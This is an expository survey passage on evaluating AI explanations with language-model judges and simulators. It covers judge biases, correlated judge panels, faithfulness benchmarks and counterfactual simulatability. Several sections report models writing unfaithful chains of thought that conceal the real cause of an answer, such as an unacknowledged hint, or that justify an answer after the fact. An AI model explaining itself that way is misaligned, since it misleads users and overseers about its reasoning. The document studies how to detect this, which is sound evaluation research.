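People may share some of the biases of language-model judges. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people and 14 language models rated explanations of why a system had recommended a film. The system follows links in a database, for example from a film the viewer has watched, to its genre, to another film. A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers varied the information they gave it. People rated 100 of the explanations, 20 from each of five groups, using six statements, including one about whether the explanation helped them understand the recommendation.

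| What the writer had to work with | People's mean rating (1–5) | Models' mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| The system's actual route to the film | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Viewing history, for a lay reader | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history, for a lay reader, with transparency as the goal | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Only the lay reader and the goal of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |

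Both people and models gave the lowest ratings to the first group of explanations, the only group whose writer knew how the system had reached its recommendation. People liked the last group best, although its writer knew neither how the system had reached its recommendation nor what the viewer had watched, and invented tastes for the viewer.

People and models also both gave higher ratings to longer explanations. The Spearman correlation between word count and rating was 0.458 for people and 0.506 for the models. Both also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read. The correlation between rating and a standard measure of reading ease was −0.307 for people and −0.533 for the models.

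This does not show that length itself raised the ratings, because the lowest-rated group was also the shortest, at about 28 words per explanation. People and models may have disliked bare, one-sentence explanations. Suppose the 20 explanations in that group were the shortest and the lowest rated of the 100, and length made no difference among the other 80. The ranks from 1 to 100 have a variance of 833.25, and the gap between the two groups would account for 400 of it. The expected correlation would be 400 / 833.25 = 0.48, about what the study found.

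Whatever the cause, they largely shared the preference. The difference between 0.458 and 0.506 could easily be due to chance. The gap for reading ease is larger, which suggests that dense text raises the models' ratings more than people's. However, each human average came from only about 17 people, and noise in those averages weakens the human correlation.

Penalising uncertainty, by contrast, seems to be the judges' own bias, and so is favouring their own writing. People who found an explanation persuasive also tended to say that it would help them notice wrong recommendations, perhaps because one good impression influenced their other answers. The models' ratings of these two qualities were much less closely related.

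Comparing a language-model judge's ratings with human ratings can reveal biases that only the judge has. Detecting a bias that they share takes an experiment, such as padding an explanation and having both the judge and people rate the original and padded versions.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first text would give the same verdict each time the test was repeated. Qwen 3 8B came close to this in the study by Norman and colleagues. Of the 16 judges they checked, it had the most repeatable verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, and the largest position bias.

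Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, are similarly wary of unusually high agreement. They tested 54 judges on scoring answers against a reference, and four agreed with the human raters more closely than those raters typically agreed with each other. Han and colleagues note that these four may either be more reliable or oversimplify difficult cases.

A formula shows why averaging many ratings does not remove a bias. If every rating has a bias *b* and an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of *n* ratings is

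*b*² + σ²/*n*.

More ratings shrink only the second term. Suppose an explanation method deserves an average of 4.0 on a 7-point scale, but the judge adds 0.3 points because the explanations are long. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the results would look like this:

| Ratings | Typical 95% confidence interval | Chance that the interval contains 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.71 to 4.89 | 83% |
| 100 | 4.01 to 4.59 | 48% |
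| 400 | 4.15 to 4.45 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 4.27 to 4.33 | practically 0% |

Collecting more ratings from a biased judge narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias. With 25 ratings, the interval is usually wide enough to include the correct value, but with 10,000 it is so narrow around the biased estimate that it excludes that value.

A bias that adds 0.3 points to every method's score would not change their ranking, but one that raises only the scores of methods with longer explanations would create a false difference between methods. Even a length bias of 0.15 points could have produced the whole 0.14-point gap in clarity that XAI-Arena found statistically significant, because a significance test rules out chance but not bias.

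### Panels of judges

Evaluators often combine several judges, but the judges' mistakes cancel out only as far as they differ. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with uncorrelated errors count as nine, and nine that always err together count as one.

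*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language-model judges from seven model families on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

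The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, but would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. The best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of judges, and having the judges reason first lowered it to 1.94.

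Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on such tasks. The comparison is biased in people's favor because their own majority vote defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made would not count as one.

Other panels show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference between families.

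A small panel can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE*'s panel was more accurate than any of its members. Kohli's best judge matched or beat the full panel on every task, but an evaluator without the correct answers would not know which judge was best. Five judges provided 90 percent as much independent evidence as all nine, so there is little reason to pay for many more.

The 14 models in the film study rated explanations, which none of these panels did. The models' scores differed considerably, but they tended to rank the explanations in a similar order, with an average Kendall's tau (a rank correlation similar to Spearman's) of 0.66. This suggests that the models on a panel judging explanations would also share many preferences.

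### The judge's stated reasons

Judges usually give a reason for each verdict, but the reason may not reveal a bias. It may be a rationalisation, which justifies the verdict without mentioning what led to it. Tapwal and colleagues test for this by changing only an irrelevant cue. Because the texts stay the same, neither the verdict nor the reason should change.

In one test, judges saw false labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true labels. They changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases, although the summaries were the same. With the evidence-first procedure, they did so in 5 to 22 percent. When one summary was padded, 30 to 55 percent of the judges' reasons reflected the padding, for example by describing it as detail. When one was more assertive, 48 to 67 percent reflected its tone, for example by describing it as precision.

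Tapwal and colleagues also report that false labels greatly changed the reasons given for a verdict even when the verdict stayed the same. They compared numerical representations of the texts on a scale where unrelated texts should score about 0.5, and they reported values of 0.75 to 0.81. This result is harder to trust because it implies that two reasons for the same verdict on the same summaries differed more than unrelated texts do, which is unlikely. The changed verdicts are stronger evidence because they do not depend on this measure.

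When a language-model judge praises a summary for its detail, a reader cannot tell whether useful information or just extra words raised the score. Quotations help because the reader can check that they appear in the text and support the judge's point. But even an accurate quotation may not be what determined the score.

### Correcting a known bias

A biased language-model judge may still be easier to work with than a panel of people. An evaluator can show it the same thousand pairs in both orders, or with and without padding, at little cost. If padding adds 0.3 points on average, the evaluator can subtract that amount. Statistical methods can correct other errors using a small set of trusted labels. Human panels are biased too, but each new panel has a different mix of biases, and measuring them means paying people again. In the film study, people also disagreed with each other much more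 than the models did.

This argument is sound when the bias is stable, but evaluators cannot assume that it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small position bias on chatbot answers and a strong one on summaries, so a correction based on one could be wrong for the other. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models they host without notice. Even an unchanged model's ratings can vary. When Wardatzky and colleagues allowed slight randomness in the judges' output, 8 of the 14 judges gave identical ratings in fewer than half of the repeated trials. Correction is also more urgent when developers use the scores to improve explanations, because explanations optimised against a judge tend to acquire the features it wrongly scores highly.

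Position and length biases are much easier to measure than a preference for plausible explanations over faithful ones. Swapping the order of two explanations or padding one of them should not change the verdict, so any systematic change is an error, and the evaluator can detect it without knowing which explanation is better. To measure a preference for plausibility over faithfulness, the evaluator needs explanations whose faithfulness is already known from something other than human ratings.

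## Whether language-model judges can recognise unfaithful explanations

Researchers have built several collections of explanations to test whether a judge can recognise the unfaithful ones. They used different methods to establish which explanations were unfaithful, so good scores on two collections may not mean the same thing.

Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions illustrate three jobs that a judge might have. The model refused one applicant, citing an insurmountable debt ratio, and a judge could test the soundness of this reasoning by checking whether the refusal follows from the figures in the text. If a paired application has already shown that religion changed the decision, the judge only has to read the reasoning and check whether it mentions religion. In the third job, the judge sees only the reasoning and has to say whether something unmentioned changed the decision. Most people would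 expect a faithfulness score to involve this kind of inference, but the text may not contain enough information for it.

### Finding a broken step

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested soundness using 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions in which people have marked each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. People had approved every step of these 450. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

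In one experiment, the researchers gave the judge a solution up to the altered step and asked whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In another, they gave it the whole solution and asked it to identify the step where the reasoning went wrong, if any. They also ran both experiments on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
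| **Judging one step** | | | |
| Broken steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Judging a whole solution** | | | |
| Broken solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Sound solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Broken step located exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged more of the broken steps than any other model, but it also wrongly flagged far more of the sound ones. On an equal mix of broken and sound steps, it would be right about 83 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and 91 percent for o4-mini.

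False alarms were much more common with whole solutions, which typically have 13 steps that a judge could object to. If 100 of 1,000 solutions contained a broken step, o4-mini would, at its measured rates, flag 94 of those 100 and 364 of the 900 sound ones, so about four in five of its warnings would be false. Some solutions counted as sound may contain slips that the human markers missed, but 40 percent of them are unlikely to.

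Naming the exact step is a better test than flagging the solution, because a judge that objects to everything would flag every broken solution but rarely name the right step. Guessing at random among 13 steps would succeed about 8 percent of the time, so the judges did recognise many of the breaks. Still, in 26 to 33 percent of the broken solutions, they picked the wrong step, which on average came before the break.

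The broken steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed. Symbols give a judge something definite to compare with the earlier steps. Most explanations outside mathematics are ordinary prose, so a judge may catch a smaller share of the broken steps in a loan letter or a medical explanation.

Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate the completeness of what remained from 0 to 4. At the highest setting, they removed 70 percent of the middle steps, or 6 of the 13 steps in a typical solution. The average scores were still 2.95 for GPT-4.1, 3.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 for o4-mini. The reference scores averaged 2.17, but these also came from GPT-4.1, which was given the full solution and a list of the deleted steps. Without human reference scores, it is hard to say how much the judges overrated completeness.

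The judges' insensitivity to deletions is clear even without the references. As the share of deleted middle steps rose from 10 to 70 percent, GPT-4.1's average score fell by only 0.87 points, and the other two judges' by 0.61 and 0.84. Some of this may be reasonable, since a mathematician can often follow a solution that skips routine algebra. But it suggests that a judge would often miss important omissions from a chain of thought.

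Mittal and Arike call reasoning faithful if it supports its answer, which is different from being faithful to the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be unsound but faithful, as when a model writes down an arithmetic slip it relied on, or sound but unfaithful, as when a model remembers an answer and then writes a flawless derivation. The experiment could not distinguish these cases because another model inserted the broken steps, and nobody examined how the original model had reached its answers. All three judges date from 2025, and each task used a single prompt, so newer judges or better prompts might find more of the errors, but these would still be errors in the text rather than mismatches between the text and the process that produced the answer.

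### Reading for a cause that is already known

Once an experiment has shown that a hint changed a model's answer, a language-model judge can read the chain of thought and decide whether it acknowledges the hint. This is much easier than inferring the hint's influence, but the judge's reading mistakes directly affect the measured rate of unfaithfulness.

Let *a* be the share of chains that really acknowledge the hint, *s* the share of those that the reader recognises, and *f* the share of the other chains that it wrongly credits with an acknowledgement. Then

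measured acknowledgement = *f* + *a*(*s* − *f*).

Suppose 25 percent of the chains acknowledge the hint. A lenient reader that recognises 95 percent of the acknowledgements and wrongly credits 10 percent of the other chains would report an acknowledgement rate of 31 percent. A strict reader that recognises 70 percent of the acknowledgements and wrongly credits 2 percent of the others would report 19 percent. Reading errors of this size would be enough to explain the gaps between Young's three automated methods.

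If *s* and *f* are the same for every explained model, and *s* is larger than *f*, reading errors cannot change the models' ranking by how often they acknowledge hints. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies that used different readers. The ranking can still be wrong if some models acknowledge hints less directly than others, because a strict reader would miss more of their acknowledgements.

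Readers can also disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A chain of thought might note that a professor favours option A, work through the problem, and choose A. One reader could count the mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while another could require the chain to say that the professor's opinion affected the choice. This may be why agreement between Young's methods was so low on hints that invite the model to defer to someone's opinion.

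Judges agree more when the question is narrow. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* studies explanations of decisions made by written rules, so the facts that caused each refusal are known exactly. Qwen3-14B, a small language model, listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. Gemma-3-12B also listed the facts for a sample of the explanations. Agreement between the two models' lists (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.90 for explanations by six of the 20 models studied and 0.83 for the other 14. For those 14, using Gemma's lists instead of Qwen's changed the share of explanations that passed the check by at most 4 percentage points per model.

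One of the researchers also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and those labels led to the same verdict as Qwen's 95 percent of the time. In eight of the nine disagreements, the explanation passed with Qwen's list but failed with the researcher's, so Qwen's errors mostly made explanations look better than they were.

### Labels assigned by reading the text

In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector can tell if an individual chain of thought reflects a model's internal reasoning. They collected over 1,000 chains that four language models had written for questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful, and the researchers then compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful ones. Two used language-model judges, five involved changing the reasoning or the question to see whether the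 answer changed, and the others relied on the probabilities that a model assigned to its words or on random guessing.

They scored each detector with F1, which rewards both finding the unfaithful chains and not flagging the faithful ones. On a scale from 0 to 100,

F1 = 100 × 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of unfaithful chains flagged, *FP* the number of faithful chains flagged, and *FN* the number of unfaithful chains missed.

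A language-model judge had the highest F1 in 15 of the 16 combinations of subject and explained model. The exception was biology with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where a test that deletes reasoning steps scored 66.7 and the better judge scored 42.5. The table shows scores averaged across the four subjects for the judge that assessed whole chains, for a test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning, and for random guessing.

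| Explained model | Judge | Inserting mistakes | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 57 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71 | 47 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57 | 35 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 40 | 23 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the judges did worse on the stronger models because these write more deceptively plausible explanations. That may be part of the reason, but F1 also falls when unfaithful chains are rarer, as the last column shows. The judge's advantage over random guessing falls from 34 points for Llama to 24 for Gemini, a much smaller drop than the one in its score.

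A bigger problem is that the experts labelled each chain of thought from the same information a judge sees, namely the question, the chain and the answer. Their instructions defined unfaithful chains as those that justify an answer after the fact or that contain gaps, contradictions or missing steps, and the judge's prompt described the same two kinds. A high score therefore shows that the judge applies these criteria much as the experts did.

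The experts' labels could be wrong even though the experts agreed. Their kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Like other raters, they could not see how the model reached its answer, so they would probably label a coherent chain of reasoning faithful even if it hid the real cause of the answer.

Labels of unfaithfulness can also be uncertain, as one published example shows. A model had to say what the word "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it had never been an abbreviation, and correctly chose the option that said so. The experts labelled this chain unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the chain contains no obvious reversal, and nothing in the text shows how the model arrived at its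 choice.

The experts also called chains unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong (52 percent, compared with 23 percent when it was right), although their instructions said that correctness was not the issue. Models may be more likely to invent a justification when they do not know the answer. But poor reasoning also has more visible gaps and contradictions, so the experts could have found this difference even if both groups of chains were equally faithful.

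Scoring detectors against such labels would often count the correct detection of a coherent but unfaithful chain as a false alarm. Agreement between the experts and the test that inserts mistakes ranged from a kappa of −0.15 to 0.54, depending on the subject and the model. Shen and colleagues treat low agreement as a weakness of these tests, but it could also mean that the tests and the experts were measuring different things. The tests are also an imperfect standard, because a model that relies on its written reasoning may notice an inserted mistake, correct it and give the same answer as before.

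Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal reasoning cannot be observed. They argue that unfaithfulness often leaves traces in the text, and use these traces as a practical substitute. They say future work should check the traces against what happens inside the model.

Some of their examples support this defence. In one, a model had to identify a man called Bernie who became famous in the 1980s for a controversial act. It correctly chose Goetz, but described his case as one in which a woman bit a man on a subway train. That story is invented and could hardly have led the model to the right name. The model more likely associated Goetz with the description for a reason it did not write down. A reader who knows the real case could tell from the text that the explanation is unfaithful.

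Such signs are much better evidence that a chain is unfaithful than their absence is that it is faithful. The benchmark can measure whether a judge notices the kinds of flaws that experts notice, which is useful for discarding bad explanations, but not how many unfaithful explanations the judge would miss, because the experts may have missed the same ones.

### Scores that follow the method's name

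Feature attributions are easier to test than chains of thought, because an evaluator can remove the features they name and rerun the model. In XAI-Arena, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings of SHAP and LIME explanations with a test of this kind. The test removes features one after another, starting with the explanation's highest-ranked feature, and measures how much the model's output changes. If an explanation has identified the features that matter, the output should change a lot early on, so better ratings should go with larger changes.

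GPT-5.4's ratings did not rise with the size of the change in the removal test. The Spearman correlation was −0.127, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction. It was −0.004 for models that predict a category and −0.156 for models that predict a number, and neither figure was statistically significant. These results give no sign that GPT-5.4 could tell which explanations had picked out the important features. They do not prove that the ratings were wrong, because the size of the change also depends on the model and the data, and the removal test captures only one aspect of faithfulness.

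The faithfulness ratings correlated much more strongly with stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The correlations with three measures of stability ranged from 0.66 to 0.75. This is surprising, because GPT-5.4 received one explanation at a time and had no information about how it would change.

A difference between the two methods could account for these correlations. Suppose that every SHAP explanation is more stable than every LIME explanation and also gets a higher rating, but that within each method the ratings have nothing to do with stability. With *N* explanations, half from each method, the ranks from 1 to *N* have a variance of about *N*²/12, of which *N*²/16 comes from the gap between the methods. If there are no ties, the expected Spearman correlation is

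(*N*²/16) / (*N*²/12) = 0.75.

The reported correlations could arise even if GPT-5.4 could not tell which individual explanations were stable. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also caution that SHAP's generally higher stability and ratings may partly explain the result.

GPT-5.4 rated SHAP's faithfulness an average of 2.23 points higher than LIME's on a 7-point scale. Which of the five methods produced an explanation accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in faithfulness ratings, compared with 11 percent for clarity. Little of the variation in faithfulness ratings therefore came from differences between explanations produced by the same method, such as one SHAP explanation and another.

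The methods' reputations may explain this, because the prompt names the explanation method. GPT-5.4's training text probably included many discussions of SHAP's mathematical guarantees and LIME's instability, so the name alone could have raised or lowered a rating. The prompt also names the type of model being explained. Explanations of logistic regression, which is widely regarded as easy to interpret, scored 0.81 points higher for faithfulness than explanations of neural networks.

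These differences may be partly justified. Simple models are often easier to explain accurately, and SHAP and LIME explanations contain different information, so something other than the name could have affected the ratings. Relying on a method's reputation can also be sensible if that method is usually more faithful. But a judge that did so would rate a SHAP explanation highly even if a programming error had scrambled it.

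An evaluator could test whether a language-model judge is rating a method's reputation by swapping the method names on otherwise identical explanations, or by keeping the name and shuffling the scores among the features. If the rating changes with the name but not with the shuffling, it reflects the method's reputation. Agreement with people would not rule this out. The participants' faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.80 with GPT-5.4's, but across only four explanations, and the participants could not see how the models worked either.

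### When the judge can see the rules

A language-model judge does much better when it has information about how the decision was made. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, written rules determine who can use a computer system or who qualifies for food assistance, public housing or student aid in the United States. A program that applies these rules can compute exactly which changes would reverse a refusal.

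In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation generated by Google's Gemma-4-12B, that the family's assets were too high, is true and cites the correct regulation. But if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the housing agency will still refuse it because of the home.

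An explanation can help someone reverse a refusal only if it names at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. The family was refused for two such reasons, and the explanation covers only one. Across the 20 language models in the study, 37 percent of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason did not name enough facts to reverse the refusal.

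Three language-model judges rated models' explanations of their refusals from 1 to 5 on whether the stated reasons were true. They gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5. This was not unreasonable, because on average about 87 percent of the explanations did disclose a reason that had led to the refusal. But the judges' ratings hardly distinguished these explanations from the rest, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, since an explanation can be entirely true and still leave out part of a reason.

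The same ratings were also poor at identifying which explanations could help someone reverse a refusal, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62. The judges did better when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation, with AUROCs from 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna. For the housing family, a judge can answer the rating question by confirming that the assets exceed the limit, but it must notice the home to answer the question about changed facts.

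These figures use a generous definition of success. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it names would reverse the refusal, even if it does not say which change to make. The researchers also had three of the smaller models tell applicants what to change. Among the explanations that passed, following the advice exactly reversed the refusal only 59 to 64 percent of the time.

The judges had the full rules, the facts of the case, the decision and a sentence about how the rules combine, so they could work out the answer by applying the rules to the changed facts. Raters of faithfulness usually cannot see the mechanism behind a decision, but these judges could. The study therefore shows that a strong judge can check an explanation against known rules, but not that a judge can infer an unknown cause from the explanation.

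The researchers did not test the judges without the rules, but they did test Gemma-4-31B writing explanations without them. The share of explanations that could help someone reverse a refusal fell from 97 to 58 percent overall, and from 100 to 15 percent for public housing. Judging an explanation is a different task from writing one, but a judge without the rules would lack the same information.

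Even with the rules, an evaluator has to check whether the judge can apply them well enough. Qwen3.8-27B passed about as many explanations for correctness as the other judges did, so its much worse performance on the question about outcomes could not be predicted from its pass rate. The researchers discovered the problem because they could compute the right answers. They also cite RGDT-Bench, a benchmark of rule-based decisions, where judges were close to chance at detecting incomplete justifications.

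A neural network has no readable set of rules to put in the prompt. A judge may be able to tell whether an explanation implies that a larger account balance would have reversed a loan refusal, but checking whether that is true requires changing the balance and running the credit model again.

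## Predicting the model in place of rating the explanation

A simulator uses an explanation to predict the explained model's outputs, and an evaluator then runs the model to check the predictions. The score depends on the model's real behaviour, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation is good. A rater can approve a plausible but false explanation and never find out, whereas a simulator that follows it will make wrong predictions wherever the false reason and the real one lead to different outputs.

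### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the model's output for the explained input. In counterfactual simulation, it also sees that output and predicts what the model would do with an altered input. Doshi-Velez and Kim used the name for a slightly different task.

Simulators can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation, so the score is the improvement:

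simulatability score = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Suppose a credit model refuses every application with a repayment period over 36 months and ignores everything else. It refuses an applicant who wants 48 months and has a low account balance. One explanation correctly attributes the refusal to the period. Another attributes it to the balance, which sounds just as reasonable. Without an explanation, the simulator assumes that an applicant needs both a short period and a high balance.

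| Altered application | Model's decision | Prediction without explanation | Prediction if told "period" | Prediction if told "balance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months, low balance | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 48 months, high balance | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 24 months, high balance | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 60 months, low balance | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
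| Accuracy | | 75% | 100% | 50% |

The true explanation scores +25 points and the false one −25. If the evaluator had tested only the 24-month application with a high balance and the 60-month one with a low balance, all the predictions would have been right and both explanations would have scored zero. The test works only if the competing explanations lead to different predictions for some of the altered inputs.

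Forward simulation is also vulnerable to label leakage, where an explanation gives away the output. "This applicant is too great a risk" lets a simulator predict a refusal without learning anything about how the model decides. In *Automated Assessment of Fidelity and Interpretability* (2024), Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai had an auxiliary model predict GPT-3.5's classifications of tweets from its explanations, a test that can reward such leakage. Counterfactual simulation avoids the simplest form of the problem, because the explanation gives away the output for the original input and the simulator must predict the output for a different one.

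### Counterfactual simulatability

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced counterfactual simulatability as a test of free-form written explanations. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not a common food there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, yet it gives a wrong idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

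The researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then inferred from the explanation how the explained model would answer, and the researchers compared these inferences with its actual answers. They told people to treat this as a logic task. For example, if a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, it should also answer that pigs can, since pigs are omnivores. If no answer follows from the explanation, the question does not count.

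Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the inferred answer matches the model's:

precision = matching answers / questions that the explanation settles.

Generality measures how varied those questions are. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions, so the explanation "humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork". An explanation can be precise about a narrow range of questions, or general and wrong. Precision and generality had almost no correlation (−0.007 to 0.048, depending on the task and the similarity measure).

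Chen and colleagues tested two models on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge and on choosing which of two replies to an online post people would prefer.

| Task and type of explanation | Precision, GPT-3.5 | Precision, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, reasoning before the answer | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions, explanation after the answer | 76.8% | 83.9% |
| Choice of replies, reasoning before the answer | 86.3% | 93.0% |
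| Choice of replies, explanation after the answer | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Reasoning that came before the answer was not clearly more precise than an explanation added afterwards, although only the reasoning could have influenced the answer.

To check that the method could expose bad explanations, the researchers took questions that the models normally answered correctly and made the models justify the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. People had evidently used the explanations, and false ones had misled them.

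Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people rated it. They compared four explanations for each question, one from each combination of model and method, and the Spearman correlation averaged 0.021. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.376, so the ratings were not just noise.

But precision was also noisy. The language models wrote ten follow-up questions per explanation for the yes-or-no task, and the explanations implied answers to about 59 percent of them. For an explanation with six usable questions and a true precision of 80 percent, the measured precision would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which could hide a modest correlation. The result agrees with Hase and Bansal's finding that students' ratings did not predict their accuracy, but neither study rules out a weak relationship.

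Precision also isn't compared with predictions made without the explanation. On average, the models answered 75.9 percent of the original yes-or-no questions correctly. If the follow-ups were equally difficult, someone who ignored the explanations and always knew the right answer would match the models about 76 percent of the time. The average precision was not much higher, at 79.8 percent. The gap was much larger for the choice of replies, where accuracy was 66.7 percent and precision was 89.0 percent. But the simulator for that task was GPT-4, which was also one of the explained models, and it may have matched their choices partly because it had similar preferences.

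The researchers had checked GPT-4 against people before using it as a simulator.

| Agreement on the inferred answer (Cohen's kappa) | Yes-or-no questions | Choice of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| Between a person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| Between a person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Both levels of agreement were fairly low on the choice of replies, the task where GPT-4 replaced people. Low agreement between people may mean that many of the explanations do not clearly imply an answer, in which case no simulator could supply a reliable one.

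### Descriptions of a model's components

An evaluator can also use prediction to test a description of a component inside a model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). One language model describes what activates a neuron, a single unit of the network. A simulator reads the description and predicts the neuron's activity on each word or word fragment of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

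Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of missed payments. On the five words of "He had missed payments before", its activity is 0, 0, 2, 8 and 0. A simulator given the description "missed payments" predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.97. The false description "words about money" could lead to the same predictions and score. Adding the sentence "He made his payments early", on which the neuron stays inactive, distinguishes the two descriptions. With the false description, the simulator again predicts 10 for "payments", and the correlation over both sentences falls to 0.62, while with the correct description it stays at 0.97.

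In some later methods, the simulator only has to predict which passages activate the component at all. With either version, a high score supports a claim about when the component is active, but it does not show that the component affects the model's decision.

More recent work tests whether such descriptions help a simulator predict the model's final output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing patterns inside text classifiers. One listed the words that activated a pattern most strongly, and the other used a label written by a language model. The word lists led to better predictions in five of six kinds of prompt, with no significant difference in the sixth. Most of the paper, though, examines why higher prediction scores do not necessarily mean better explanations.

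### Simulators that already know the answer

Two recent benchmarks use language-model simulators to compare explanation methods. In ALMANACS (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), no method beat having no explanation on average across all topics. ConSim (2025) found clearer differences among methods for concept-based explanations, which describe the patterns a classifier has learned and how strongly each pattern supports or opposes a class.

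ConSim's simulator is first given 20 texts with the classifier's labels and, in some conditions, explanations. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 more texts without further explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that ignores the classifier and always gives the correct label should score about 0.5. If the texts were an ordinary sample and the classifier were 90 percent accurate, the same simulator would score 0.9, and an explanation could raise that score by at most 0.1.

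Poché, who led the work on ConSim, repeated its experiments with colleagues, using different classifiers and simulators. The better methods in the original study again did better than no explanation, and two of the weaker ones again ranked near the bottom. The researchers then added feature attributions and written rationales to the comparison, using four simulators on six datasets, including professional biographies, film reviews and comments that express emotions.

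On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they had only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They had seen no explanations and no examples of the classifier's decisions. If a simulator predicts the classifier's correct labels perfectly and matches a share *e* of its errors,

score = 0.5 + 0.5*e*,

so a score of 0.7 requires it to match at least 40 percent of the errors. Some texts may be misleading enough to fool both the classifier and the simulator, and some supposedly correct labels may be wrong. In either case, a simulator can reproduce a classifier's errors without knowing anything about that classifier.

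With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, concept explanations and attributions gave small but statistically significant improvements over the matching conditions without them. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 showed similar gains, and these three simulators agreed on about 85 percent of their predictions. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, so the choice of simulator can affect the conclusion.

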